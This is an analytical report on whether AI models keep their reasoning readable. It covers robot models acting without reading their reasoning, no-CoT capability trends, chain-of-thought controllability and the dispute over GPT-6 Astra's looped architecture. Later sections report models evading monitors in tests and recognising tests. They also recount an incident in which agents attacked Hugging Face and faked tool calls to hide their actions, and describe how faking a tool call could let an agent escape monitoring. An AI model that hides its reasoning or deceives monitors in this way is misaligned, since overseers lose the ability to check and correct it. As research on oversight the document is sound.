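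Lu and colleagues, mainly at NVIDIA, ran a better-controlled experiment, which suggests that the form of the reasoning may matter less than it seems. They trained three versions of the same model. The first was trained without reasoning text. The second learned to write reasoning and read it before choosing each movement. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same text, but they blocked its action expert from reading it. When the robot needs earlier text as a record, for example to count its button presses, TacitVLA moves first and writes the new entry while the arm is moving.

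| Measure | No reasoning | Reads its reasoning | Learned to reason, acts without reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered LIBERO scenes | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Button-pressing task | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Time per decision on LIBERO | 147 ms | 495 ms | 147 ms |

Learning to produce the reasoning improved the model's internal representation of the scene, and the action expert could use that improvement without the text. So on LIBERO and in driving, the model could skip writing when it ran. In the button-pressing task, however, the robot needed the written log, because the camera image does not show how many presses it has already made and only the log recorded the count. Without a log, the robot nearly always failed. The version without reasoning lacked both the training and the log, so the 7.7 per cent does not isolate the log's effect,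 but training alone could not have told the robot how many presses it had made.

This result also bears on reasoning in vectors. Bai and colleagues did not test a version that learned latent reasoning but acted without reading it, so their gain might also come from training. They found that the vectors for different kinds of reasoning formed separate clusters, but the action expert might make little use of the differences. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros and Gonçalves, 2026) found this problem in vision-language models that answer questions about images, where replacing the latent "imagination" steps with uninformative dummies left accuracy unchanged.

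### Whether the words steer the robot

If language is to remain the top layer, a robot must act differently when its instructions change. Benchmarks often don't show whether it does. A robot that scores 97 per cent on LIBERO may be following the instructions, or it may be recognising each scene and repeating the movement it learned there.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Rewriting the instructions in richer language lowered success by 14.0 to 49.7 points, depending on the model, and by 25.3 on average. That was the second-smallest effect of the seven. Moving the camera lowered success by more than 75 points for some models.

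A small drop after rewording is ambiguous, because a model would carry on as before whether it understood the new sentence or ignored all sentences. The team therefore ran two more tests. With the instruction left blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that vary the object, but much worse on the long ones. When the instruction named a different target, for example "pick up the tomato sauce" instead of "pick up the alphabet soup" with both in view, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object.

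*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results from a similar test on π0. The test replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", so the robot could infer the task only from what it saw. The last column shows results for the same model with an added technique, Residual Affordance Steering.

| LIBERO suite | π0 | π0 with the added technique |
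|---|---|---|
| Object | 43.4% | 96.2% |
| Long | 30.2% | 69.4% |
| Spatial | 29.2% | 79.0% |
| Goal | 2.2% | 5.4% |

A robot that picks the right object 96 per cent of the time when told only to "do something" must be getting the task from the scene. This is possible in the Object suite because each target comes with its own set of other objects, so the robot can identify the target from what surrounds it. The Goal suite has ten different goals in a single scene, so the robot cannot tell from the scene which one the person wants. With normal instructions, π0 scores 95.8 per cent on the Goal suite, according to Bai and colleagues, so words accounted for nearly all of its success there.

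*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reached the same conclusion by testing OpenVLA-OFT with instructions that conflicted with the scene. Over 21,350 episodes, the policy received instructions that belonged to other tasks. When the layout predicted the task, it ignored the instruction.

The training data probably explains much of this. If every recording of a particular table shows the robot lifting the soup, a model can reach zero training error without using the instruction. The wording also varies little. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training sets in which fewer than 2 per cent of the instructions were linguistically unique. The remedy would then be more recordings of different tasks in the same scene, with more varied wording in the instructions. Google's team trained Gemini Robotics 1.5 on thousands of tasks and reports that it handles paraphrases, typing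 errors and other languages better than its earlier models, but those are the same sort of rewording tests, which a model can pass while ignoring the instruction.

Handling visual changes well does not guarantee that a robot model will follow reworded instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ranked open robot models on altered scenes and on paraphrased instructions. The model that led on altered scenes, with an average of 85.31 per cent, came fourth on paraphrases. A model that bases its actions on predicted video also did poorly with changed wording, which counts against the idea that an underlying world model would make a robot follow instructions more closely.

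*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) is a little more encouraging. It altered words in the instructions, looked inside the network, and found that language does influence the predicted action. However, it compared single predictions with the original recording and did not let the robot carry out a whole task under the changed instruction, so the new wording may have altered the movement slightly without making the robot do what it was asked.

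### A thin label, or a goal

These findings support the objection that, in a mixed design, the text layer might survive as a label on decisions that the vectors below have already made. Figure produced training data in much this way. The company had a vision-language model watch clips of operated robots and then write the instruction that would have led to each movement. TacitVLA is more worrying. Lu and colleagues suggest that their model could write its reasoning during the movement to help people interpret what a self-driving car is doing, but the car's steering would not depend on that text. Someone who read "slowing for the pedestrian" would be reading a second output of the same network, which might or might not match the real cause of the braking.

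An accurate label can also leave out most of what matters. "Put the cup on the shelf" doesn't specify how fast the arm should move or whether it may push another cup aside. The action expert determines these details in continuous numbers.

Defenders of the mix reply that the text still sets the goal, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Google's robots failed half as often when a better planner wrote their instructions, and π0 could hardly do anything in the Goal suite without instructions. Similarly, a person asked to fetch a cup doesn't explain how they will move their fingers, but the request still determines what they fetch. Someone directing a robot only needs a change in the instruction to reliably change the result.

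I think the reply holds for instructions and for written memory, and the objection holds for explanations.

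## How much frontier models already reason without writing it down

TacitVLA, the robot model that learned to write out its reasoning, drove a simulated car just as well when its action network could not read the text. The four views first disagree about whether large language models can also do without written reasoning. If hard tasks still need written steps, the most capable agents will keep reasoning in text until somebody builds a different kind of model. If hard tasks need fewer and fewer written steps, agents built much like today's could gradually stop writing out their reasoning.

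Researchers measure how much a model can reason internally by testing what it can still do when they stop it from writing a chain of thought. They call this its no-CoT capability.

### Three minutes of unwritten reasoning

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 study by Redwood Research and partner organisations, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-relevant questions. Some questions require a single token, others a longer answer or several rounds of tool use. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

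The team measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. One was the average time a person would need with a calculator, paper and pencil but no AI. Recorded times were available for some benchmarks, the team ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after being given examples of human times. The other measure was the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight.

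For each model, they then fitted a curve to its success rate, which amounts to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human needs to answer a question, b sets how quickly success falls off on longer questions, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the question length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h were 3 minutes and b were 1, the model would solve 75 per cent of one-minute questions and 20 per cent of twelve-minute ones. A model with a three-minute horizon therefore solves some much longer questions and fails some shorter ones.

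| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time (95% interval) | Projection for 2028 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | about 7 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| o3-mini's reasoning tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days (341–571) | about 3,700 | about 12,000 |

The interval for human time is wide, but even its slow end gives almost 10 minutes by 2030. The trend also held when the team left out any one model or used only questions with measured human times. The second check matters because Claude's estimates are the weakest part of the method. The doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days across subject areas.

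The horizon doesn't measure reasoning alone, because models can answer some benchmark questions from memory. It may also be too low, because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately and might do better with prompts that suited them. Ward and colleagues present their figure as a lower bound on the reasoning a model could do unseen, and they don't claim that current models are hiding anything. Some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

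Someone with a calculator might take two or three minutes to trace the missing cent in the invoice to the rounding of tax. By this measure, GPT-5.5 would have a roughly even chance of finding the cause without writing anything down. Ward and colleagues think the reasoning a person can do in three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for a complicated long-term plan, such as agreeing with other copies of the model to work against their developers.

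### The gap to written reasoning is widening

METR estimated that the horizon for software tasks doubles every 182 days when models can write out their reasoning. At that rate, the horizon grows about 16-fold in two years, compared with about fourfold without written reasoning. The two trends come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. If both continue, the advantage of writing out reasoning will grow about fourfold every two years.

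Models can do more and more tasks without written steps, but the difficulty of the hardest tasks they can do with written steps has grown faster. Ward and colleagues find that these two trends separate after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. A developer who dropped the chain of thought from a coding agent would lose several years of progress on long jobs. This favours the view that the most capable agents will keep working in language.

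The ratio between the two horizons doesn't help someone monitoring what an agent is thinking. They need to catch particular decisions, and a decision that takes a person five minutes may have left a written trace in 2025 but may leave none in 2028.

### What raises no-CoT capability

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues measured how pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models affect how well a model reasons without writing it down (no-CoT capability). They also measured the effect of each on how well a model can shape its chain of thought on instruction while still solving the task (CoT controllability). The models ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

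Better pre-training raised no-CoT capability. The team measured the quality of a base model, meaning a model that has been through pre-training only, by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(loss / N)

The loss is the quantity that pre-training reduces, summed over a text, and N is the number of tokens the model predicts in that text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers therefore already aim for lower perplexity when they train on more text with more computing power.

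A likely reason for the link is that people leave out steps when they write. A web page may give the prices of three items and then the total with tax, without the working. To predict the total, a model has to calculate it in the pass that produces the first digits. As a model gets better at predicting text of this kind, it also gets better at reasoning without writing down the steps, whether or not its developer intends it.

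Extra depth can't explain most of the growth. OpenAI's chief scientist puts Astra's serial depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but a time horizon that doubles every 373 days grows roughly tenfold over the three and a half years between them. Models have probably become better at using the layers they have. A model that has learned a result in training can recall it instead of deriving it, which frees later layers for the rest of the problem.

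Some changes of architecture also raised no-CoT capability in OpenAI's study. Pre-training can move some reasoning into latent space even in an ordinary transformer, although the four views usually treat such a move as something developers would choose, by feeding vectors back into the model or looping its layers. The transformer still reads and writes text, and its chain of thought may look unchanged, but it does more of its reasoning in the vectors it computes between one token and the next.

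### The jump to GPT-6 Astra

The numbers for Astra, in September 2026, were much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a greatly expanded set of tasks that the model can do with reasoning switched off. Some require it to give a number immediately, so it could not have moved its working into a tool call or the text of its answer. OpenAI has no current plans to offer this setting to customers.

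The card also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines models before release. On competition mathematics, the institute estimated Astra's 50 per cent time horizon without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This 8.6-fold increase from one model to the next would have taken a little over three years at the average rate Ward and colleagues found, and about two years at the rate for their fastest subject.

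UK AISI warns that the estimate may be too high because some of the problems or their answers may have been in Astra's training data. That would especially distort this kind of test, because a model that remembers an answer can give it without reasoning. The institute also had limited time. OpenAI's own tests support the direction of the change, but the estimate of its size comes from one set of mathematics problems.

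Astra also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because it may use recurrent depth as well. The slower trend since GPT-2 and OpenAI's result on perplexity are better evidence of that effect.

### Control over the written reasoning

A model might also keep writing out its reasoning while the text becomes a poorer record of how it reached the answer. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities published a first broad test of controllability, a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as a genetics question to reason through without using the word "chromosome".

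Nearly all models did badly when instructed to control what they wrote in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek's R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10 per cent. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, puts the top of the range at about 15.4 per cent. The same models followed such instructions far more often in their final answers, between 37.8 and 69.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, remarked on the mistake in its reasoning and then used it four more times. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

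OpenAI saw these results as good news because a model that cannot reshape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either, but the situation had changed six months later.

| Model | OpenAI, chains of 10,000 characters | OpenAI, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | – | 1.7% | – |
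| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 16.1% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 60.9% | 93% |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because longer chains are harder to control and 10,000 characters is about 2,500 tokens. In the third column, where length is roughly constant, the score rose about 36-fold between GPT-5.5 and Astra. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reported. In one example, the researchers asked for reasoning in alternating capital and small letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain discussing whether to comply and then did not, while Astra wrote a short, correct solution in the required style.

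The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability seems to have reversed. In the March study, training with verifiable rewards cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. But Astra's controllability, unlike that of OpenAI's earlier models, rose during reinforcement learning, and the November study lists reinforcement learning and model-generated data among the things that can increase it. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. It is also quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the difference in controllability, but that statement does not cover no-CoT capability.

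OpenAI found that controllability and no-CoT capability rose together, which would make sense if a model that needs its text less has more freedom over what the text contains. When the researchers asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about anything else, it described a mug on a sunlit desk in its chain of thought, which contributed nothing to the answer, and then answered correctly. It could not have done this on a problem that took thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve.

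Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, as Wang, Low and colleagues stress. No-CoT capability shows what reasoning a model could leave out, but the model may write it down anyway. Controllability shows whether a model follows instructions about its reasoning. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* explains that researchers test this because current models seem to lack a motive to evade monitoring, and may fail for unrelated reasons when given one. According to Inc. Russia, some of OpenAI's tests found that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. OpenAI nevertheless concludes from the two proxies together that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models scale.

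### What happened to monitoring itself

Monitorability can also be tested more directly. One model does a task, a second model reads the record and answers a question about what the first one did, and researchers compare its answers with the truth. OpenAI used a suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), which scores the monitor by

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

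A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the bad runs and clears 90 per cent of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Some tests change the conditions, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and measure whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. Others require it to identify the steps a model took or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

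Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, much of the gap closed, especially for longer chains. It did not close in two tests, where a change in the prompt shifted Astra's answers but Astra wrote a reason in its chain of thought without mentioning the change.

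The pattern is better explained by the model not needing to write its reasoning down than by the model hiding it. Astra's actions were easier for a monitor to interpret than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra. OpenAI points out that actions are limited as evidence. Deleting a database is incriminating by itself, but a poor result on a research task could be an honest mistake or a deliberate one, and often only the chain of thought would show which.

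In tests where OpenAI told its models to evade monitors, Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, did better still in some of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also reports more signs that the newer model recognises when it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, concludes that OpenAI should expect chain-of-thought monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most. He accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

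UK AISI sees the same trend in its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May. One of these properties is readability. UK AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol and uses more unclear phrases. Preliminary evidence suggests that its reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

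### What still needs written steps

Models still write out long chains of dependent steps. OpenAI tested this with mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens and that it could not solve without a chain of thought. The researchers gave Astra these problems as secret side tasks during ordinary programming work. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk is mostly confined to tasks that need no chain of thought. Chain-of-thought controllability also falls as chains lengthen, in both UK AISI's and OpenAI's tests.

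Better unwritten reasoning also doesn't replace memory. It would not have given the robot its count of button presses, and a coding agent that works for days needs notes for the same reason, unless developers store its memory in vectors.

An agent's job can be long even though each decision in it is short. Fixing a program may take a person a day, but most of that day goes to choices that take a minute or two, such as which file to open and which test to run. A model with a 30-minute horizon could make most of those choices without writing down its reasons, and use a chain of thought only where it got stuck. If it chose badly, it would correct course after the next test result. The programmer whose invoice came out a cent short would still see the one-line fix and the passing test, but the record might not explain why the tax should be rounded only once.

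## Whether developers will give up readable reasoning for efficiency: the case of GPT-6 Astra

As a model gets better at predicting text, it needs to write down less of its reasoning, even if its developer doesn't intend this. A developer can also reduce that need deliberately by choosing a design that does more computation before each token, which can make the model cheaper to run. The first public dispute over such a choice began in September 2026 and concerned OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

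### What researchers asked of developers

The dispute drew on a request from July 2025, when Korbak and colleagues published their position paper on readable chains of thought. Its roughly forty authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper.

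The request was mild enough that a developer could weigh monitorability, decide that performance mattered more, and still have done what the paper asked. The authors also wrote that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their employers, so no company had promised anything. Some people nevertheless treated unreadable reasoning as off limits. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the reports about Astra were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

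### What OpenAI confirmed

Adler was reacting to *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which The Information published on 1 September 2026. It cited an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, who said that the model uses recurrent depth, or looping. According to the article, the technique had improved performance, but Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. The article said this might not be a serious problem in Astra itself, and that much of the worry inside OpenAI and elsewhere was about what developers would do with the technique next.

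About four hours later, Pachocki wrote on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses looping. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

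Other journalists got slightly different answers. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra loops. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes The Information's account and says it did not set out to make Astra write less. These answers are compatible if OpenAI objects to The Information's claims about readability but not to its claims about the architecture.

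| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra runs some layers more than once per token | an unnamed source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep the reasoning legible | The Information; OpenAI researchers, according to Kahn |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement, without a method of calculation |
| Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI's own system card |
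| How many passes Astra makes, and whether OpenAI could easily raise the number | unknown |
| How much of the loss of monitorability comes from looping | unknown; OpenAI says little or none |

### What looping saves

Looping is attractive because a model's weights take up expensive memory on the chips that run it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* gives the example of a 100-layer model looped twice, which might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model. If each layer had 10 billion one-byte weights, the looped model would need one terabyte of memory and the 200-layer model two. Both would do about the same arithmetic per token, because both run 200 layers.

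The comparison with a wider model is less clear. A comment reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites a study in which running a block of layers twice improved a model about as much as giving it 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. It would need 27.5 per cent less memory but do 45 per cent more arithmetic per token if every layer ran twice. That is worthwhile for a company whose chips spend more time fetching weights than multiplying them. Another commenter attributes the whole advantage of Loopie, a looped model from July 2026, to this trade-off, and puts the gain in speed at about 30 per cent.

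Looping could also save money by shortening the chain of thought. Suppose a model with 100 layers needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem, which takes 100,000 layer runs. If a second pass through the layers let it manage with 400 tokens, it would need only 80,000 layer runs. The user would wait for 400 tokens instead of 1,000, and anyone monitoring the model would have 600 fewer tokens to read. Conversely, according to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power, which a company answering millions of requests has to pay for on every one.

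### Whether twice the depth is a small change

Several researchers thought the first reactions were too strong. The researcher xuan, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, pointed out that looped models keep the chain of thought and only fit more computation into each forward pass, much as extra layers would. She would worry more if Astra did the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first called the report "very bad if true", then welcomed Pachocki's figure, which he took to show only a minor increase in depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* similarly argues that 32 layers looped twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

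Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks a limit on depth may guarantee very little. He has been asking specialists in circuit complexity about the idea, and so far they agree that the limit has to be very low to be useful. Measurements of what models can do without written reasoning also suggest that small changes in depth matter. The post cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do this way, so twice as many layers would lengthen those tasks about sixfold. The post's writer is not very confident in the estimate and expects repeating a pass through existing layers to help less than adding new ones. Even so, a depth limit of "within a factor of two" covers a wide range of abilities.

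It is also uncertain how much depth an agent would need to escape its monitors. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Some of them faked tool calls, so the record did not show what they had done. The incident convinced the post's writer that hiding from monitors takes less unwritten reasoning than he had thought. An agent would only have to find a way to fake a tool call, and could then do the rest of its thinking inside the fake call instead of working out a complete plan in one forward pass. He doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a reliable strategy of this kind, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be.

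Pachocki's figure also depends on what OpenAI counted. If a developer saved memory by keeping a single store of attention data that each pass overwrites, the first pass on a new token would read what the last pass on the previous token had left there. A calculation could then continue from token to token without going through text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises this possibility against the usual reassurance that a few passes add little depth. Pachocki's statement would rule out such a design if OpenAI calculated the depth of the whole computation, which would be far above GPT-4's, but not if OpenAI counted only the layers run for each token.

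### Whether developers would turn the number up

The critics were mostly worried about later models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the reported change "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". After Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt pointed out that a low figure was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He wanted to know whether OpenAI could deploy Astra at much greater depth with little or no further training, and whether the design made it natural to scale up depth in the next model. His colleague Buck Shlegeris also worried that OpenAI could now increase recurrence massively. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still saw the beginning of a race to the bottom, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

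An adjustable number of passes is technically plausible. Developers can train a looped model with few passes and it may then work with more, whereas they have to train a deeper ordinary model at full depth from the start, which is slow and expensive. Huginn, the research model built by Geiping and colleagues, was trained with an average of 32 passes and could run with 64.

Published models give less support to the idea of a race towards hundreds of passes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a survey of looped models, which Anthropic's Claude Fable compiled for the writer from papers he had mostly not read. According to the survey, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, uses 32 passes, still the most of any model that size or larger. Ouro, from 2025, uses four passes, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, uses two. In one set of small experiments,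 ordinary looped models got worse somewhere between three and six passes and failed completely at nine. So the most efficient number of passes currently seems to be small, but nobody outside the leading companies knows whether that holds for models hundreds of times larger.

### Whether architecture was to blame

OpenAI's researchers agree with their critics that monitorability is falling, but disagree about why. Pachocki gives three reasons in the essay *An Alien Mind*, published five days after the article.

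- Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between them and the private reasoning that OpenAI tries not to supervise.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pre-training makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

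The list does not include architecture. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, also attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. He wrote that the day a leading company trains a frontier-scale recurrent model, or one that people cannot monitor for some other reason, would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", but that this day had not come.

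*Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the decline to better capabilities but argues that they cannot explain all of it. It estimates that a model of Astra's general ability would have a no-CoT time horizon of five to nine minutes on competition mathematics, but the UK AI Security Institute measured about 30 minutes. Reinforcement learning had also made earlier OpenAI models worse at controlling their chains of thought, but Astra got better at it. The paper therefore suggests that something else changed, perhaps the looping or the training. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems before, which weakens the first argument but not the second.

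In September, Pachocki said that monitorability was falling "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI qualified this position in November, when its monitorability study linked some architecture changes to better reasoning without a chain of thought. Both statements can be true, since the study's summary does not identify the changes or how much they contributed to Astra. But OpenAI can no longer be cited for the view that architecture makes no difference.

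The cause determines which restraints could work. If looping caused most of the loss of readable reasoning, an agreement to limit depth would preserve much of what monitors can now read. If Pachocki and Korbak are right, such an agreement would slow the loss without stopping it, and developers would have to hold back more capable models until they had another way to check them. Pachocki accepts this, writing that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

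### Promises and rules

OpenAI's firmest published promise is in Astra's system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. The company says it will accept only a limited further loss of monitorability unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave no number for the limit, so when GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor in some tests of evading monitors, outsiders could not tell how much closer OpenAI had come to it.

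OpenAI's rule against grading chains of thought in training is clearer, but the company disclosed that it had broken the rule by mistake with some models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the rule. Anthropic has reported a similar accident.

Many people on both sides want a commitment that covers every leading company. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to get an industry-wide standard written, with careful technical specifications. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI called for a commitment across laboratories to avoid neuralese, and her colleague Micah Carroll called for shared limits on monitorability. An agreement would help because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable gives up any efficiency gains on its own, while everyone benefits from AI systems that people can check.

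Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang, Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni shared first authorship of the July 2025 paper. Balesni wrote that the three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments, and Korbak believes he was fired for raising concerns about monitoring. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns. Understanding AI does not judge which account is true. Either way, OpenAI lost three of the employees who had argued hardest for a commitment. In a joint letter, the three wrote that companies that still rely on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that further reduce it.

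Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) is the most detailed plan for checking what companies do. It has three parts.

1. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, by interviewing employees if they could not see the architecture. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, if they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.
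2. Companies would share their evidence about monitorability, and outside experts would review it about every six months and run experiments of their own.
3. Each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them was safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

This would answer most of the questions Greenblatt asked about Astra. It would not stop a company from building a deeper model, since the proposal sets no maximum depth. Redwood Research also warns that agents could share stored vectors with each other in ways that raise the measured depth only slightly.

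OpenAI has signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. According to TNW, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, covering evaluations, safety measures and the findings of outside evaluators. They must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. A company can meet these requirements whether or not its models reason in words.

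### Other developers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same practical reason as OpenAI to keep reasoning readable. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compared the three companies' disclosures up to 30 October and found that all three depend on reading their models' reasoning and consider that ability fragile. Anthropic uses weaker models to review transcripts of its internal agents after the fact, and for part of the traffic it samples only 0.2 per cent. Google DeepMind researchers have published the depth of some of the company's open models. These are monitoring practices and measurements, so neither company would break a promise by adopting a looped architecture.

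Chinese developers are further from any commitment. TNW's list of the organisations behind the 2025 paper includes no Chinese company, and the team behind Nanbeige, a small Chinese model, has already openly released a looped design. An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers, but Pachocki has suggested that international bodies could enforce safety standards, which would reach further.

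### How much developers need the text themselves

Self-interest may restrain developers more than any of these rules. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later replayed the incident with improved monitors and says they would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. Carroll expects monitoring to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the same applies to irresponsible developers, since few customers would want an unreliable agent that nobody can check.

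That incentive will last only as long as the text is the best way to check a model, and people at OpenAI disagree about how long that will be. Joshua Achiam thinks the chain of thought was always too fragile to rely on, and that any safety strategy that needs it to stay readable is doomed. His colleague roon predicts that within a year, tools that read a model's internal vectors will work at least as well for monitoring it as its chain of thought. Greenblatt doubts this, and thinks those tools could overtake the chain of thought within a year only if the chain of thought loses nearly all its value. Neel Nanda, who works on such tools at Google DeepMind, calls the chain of thought the best tool available for safety.

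Some evidence already suggests that readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in GPT-6 Astra's records. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. The number of records is not public, and OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective. Models from one family may share blind spots, so a different monitor might have done better. In other published tests, adding the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

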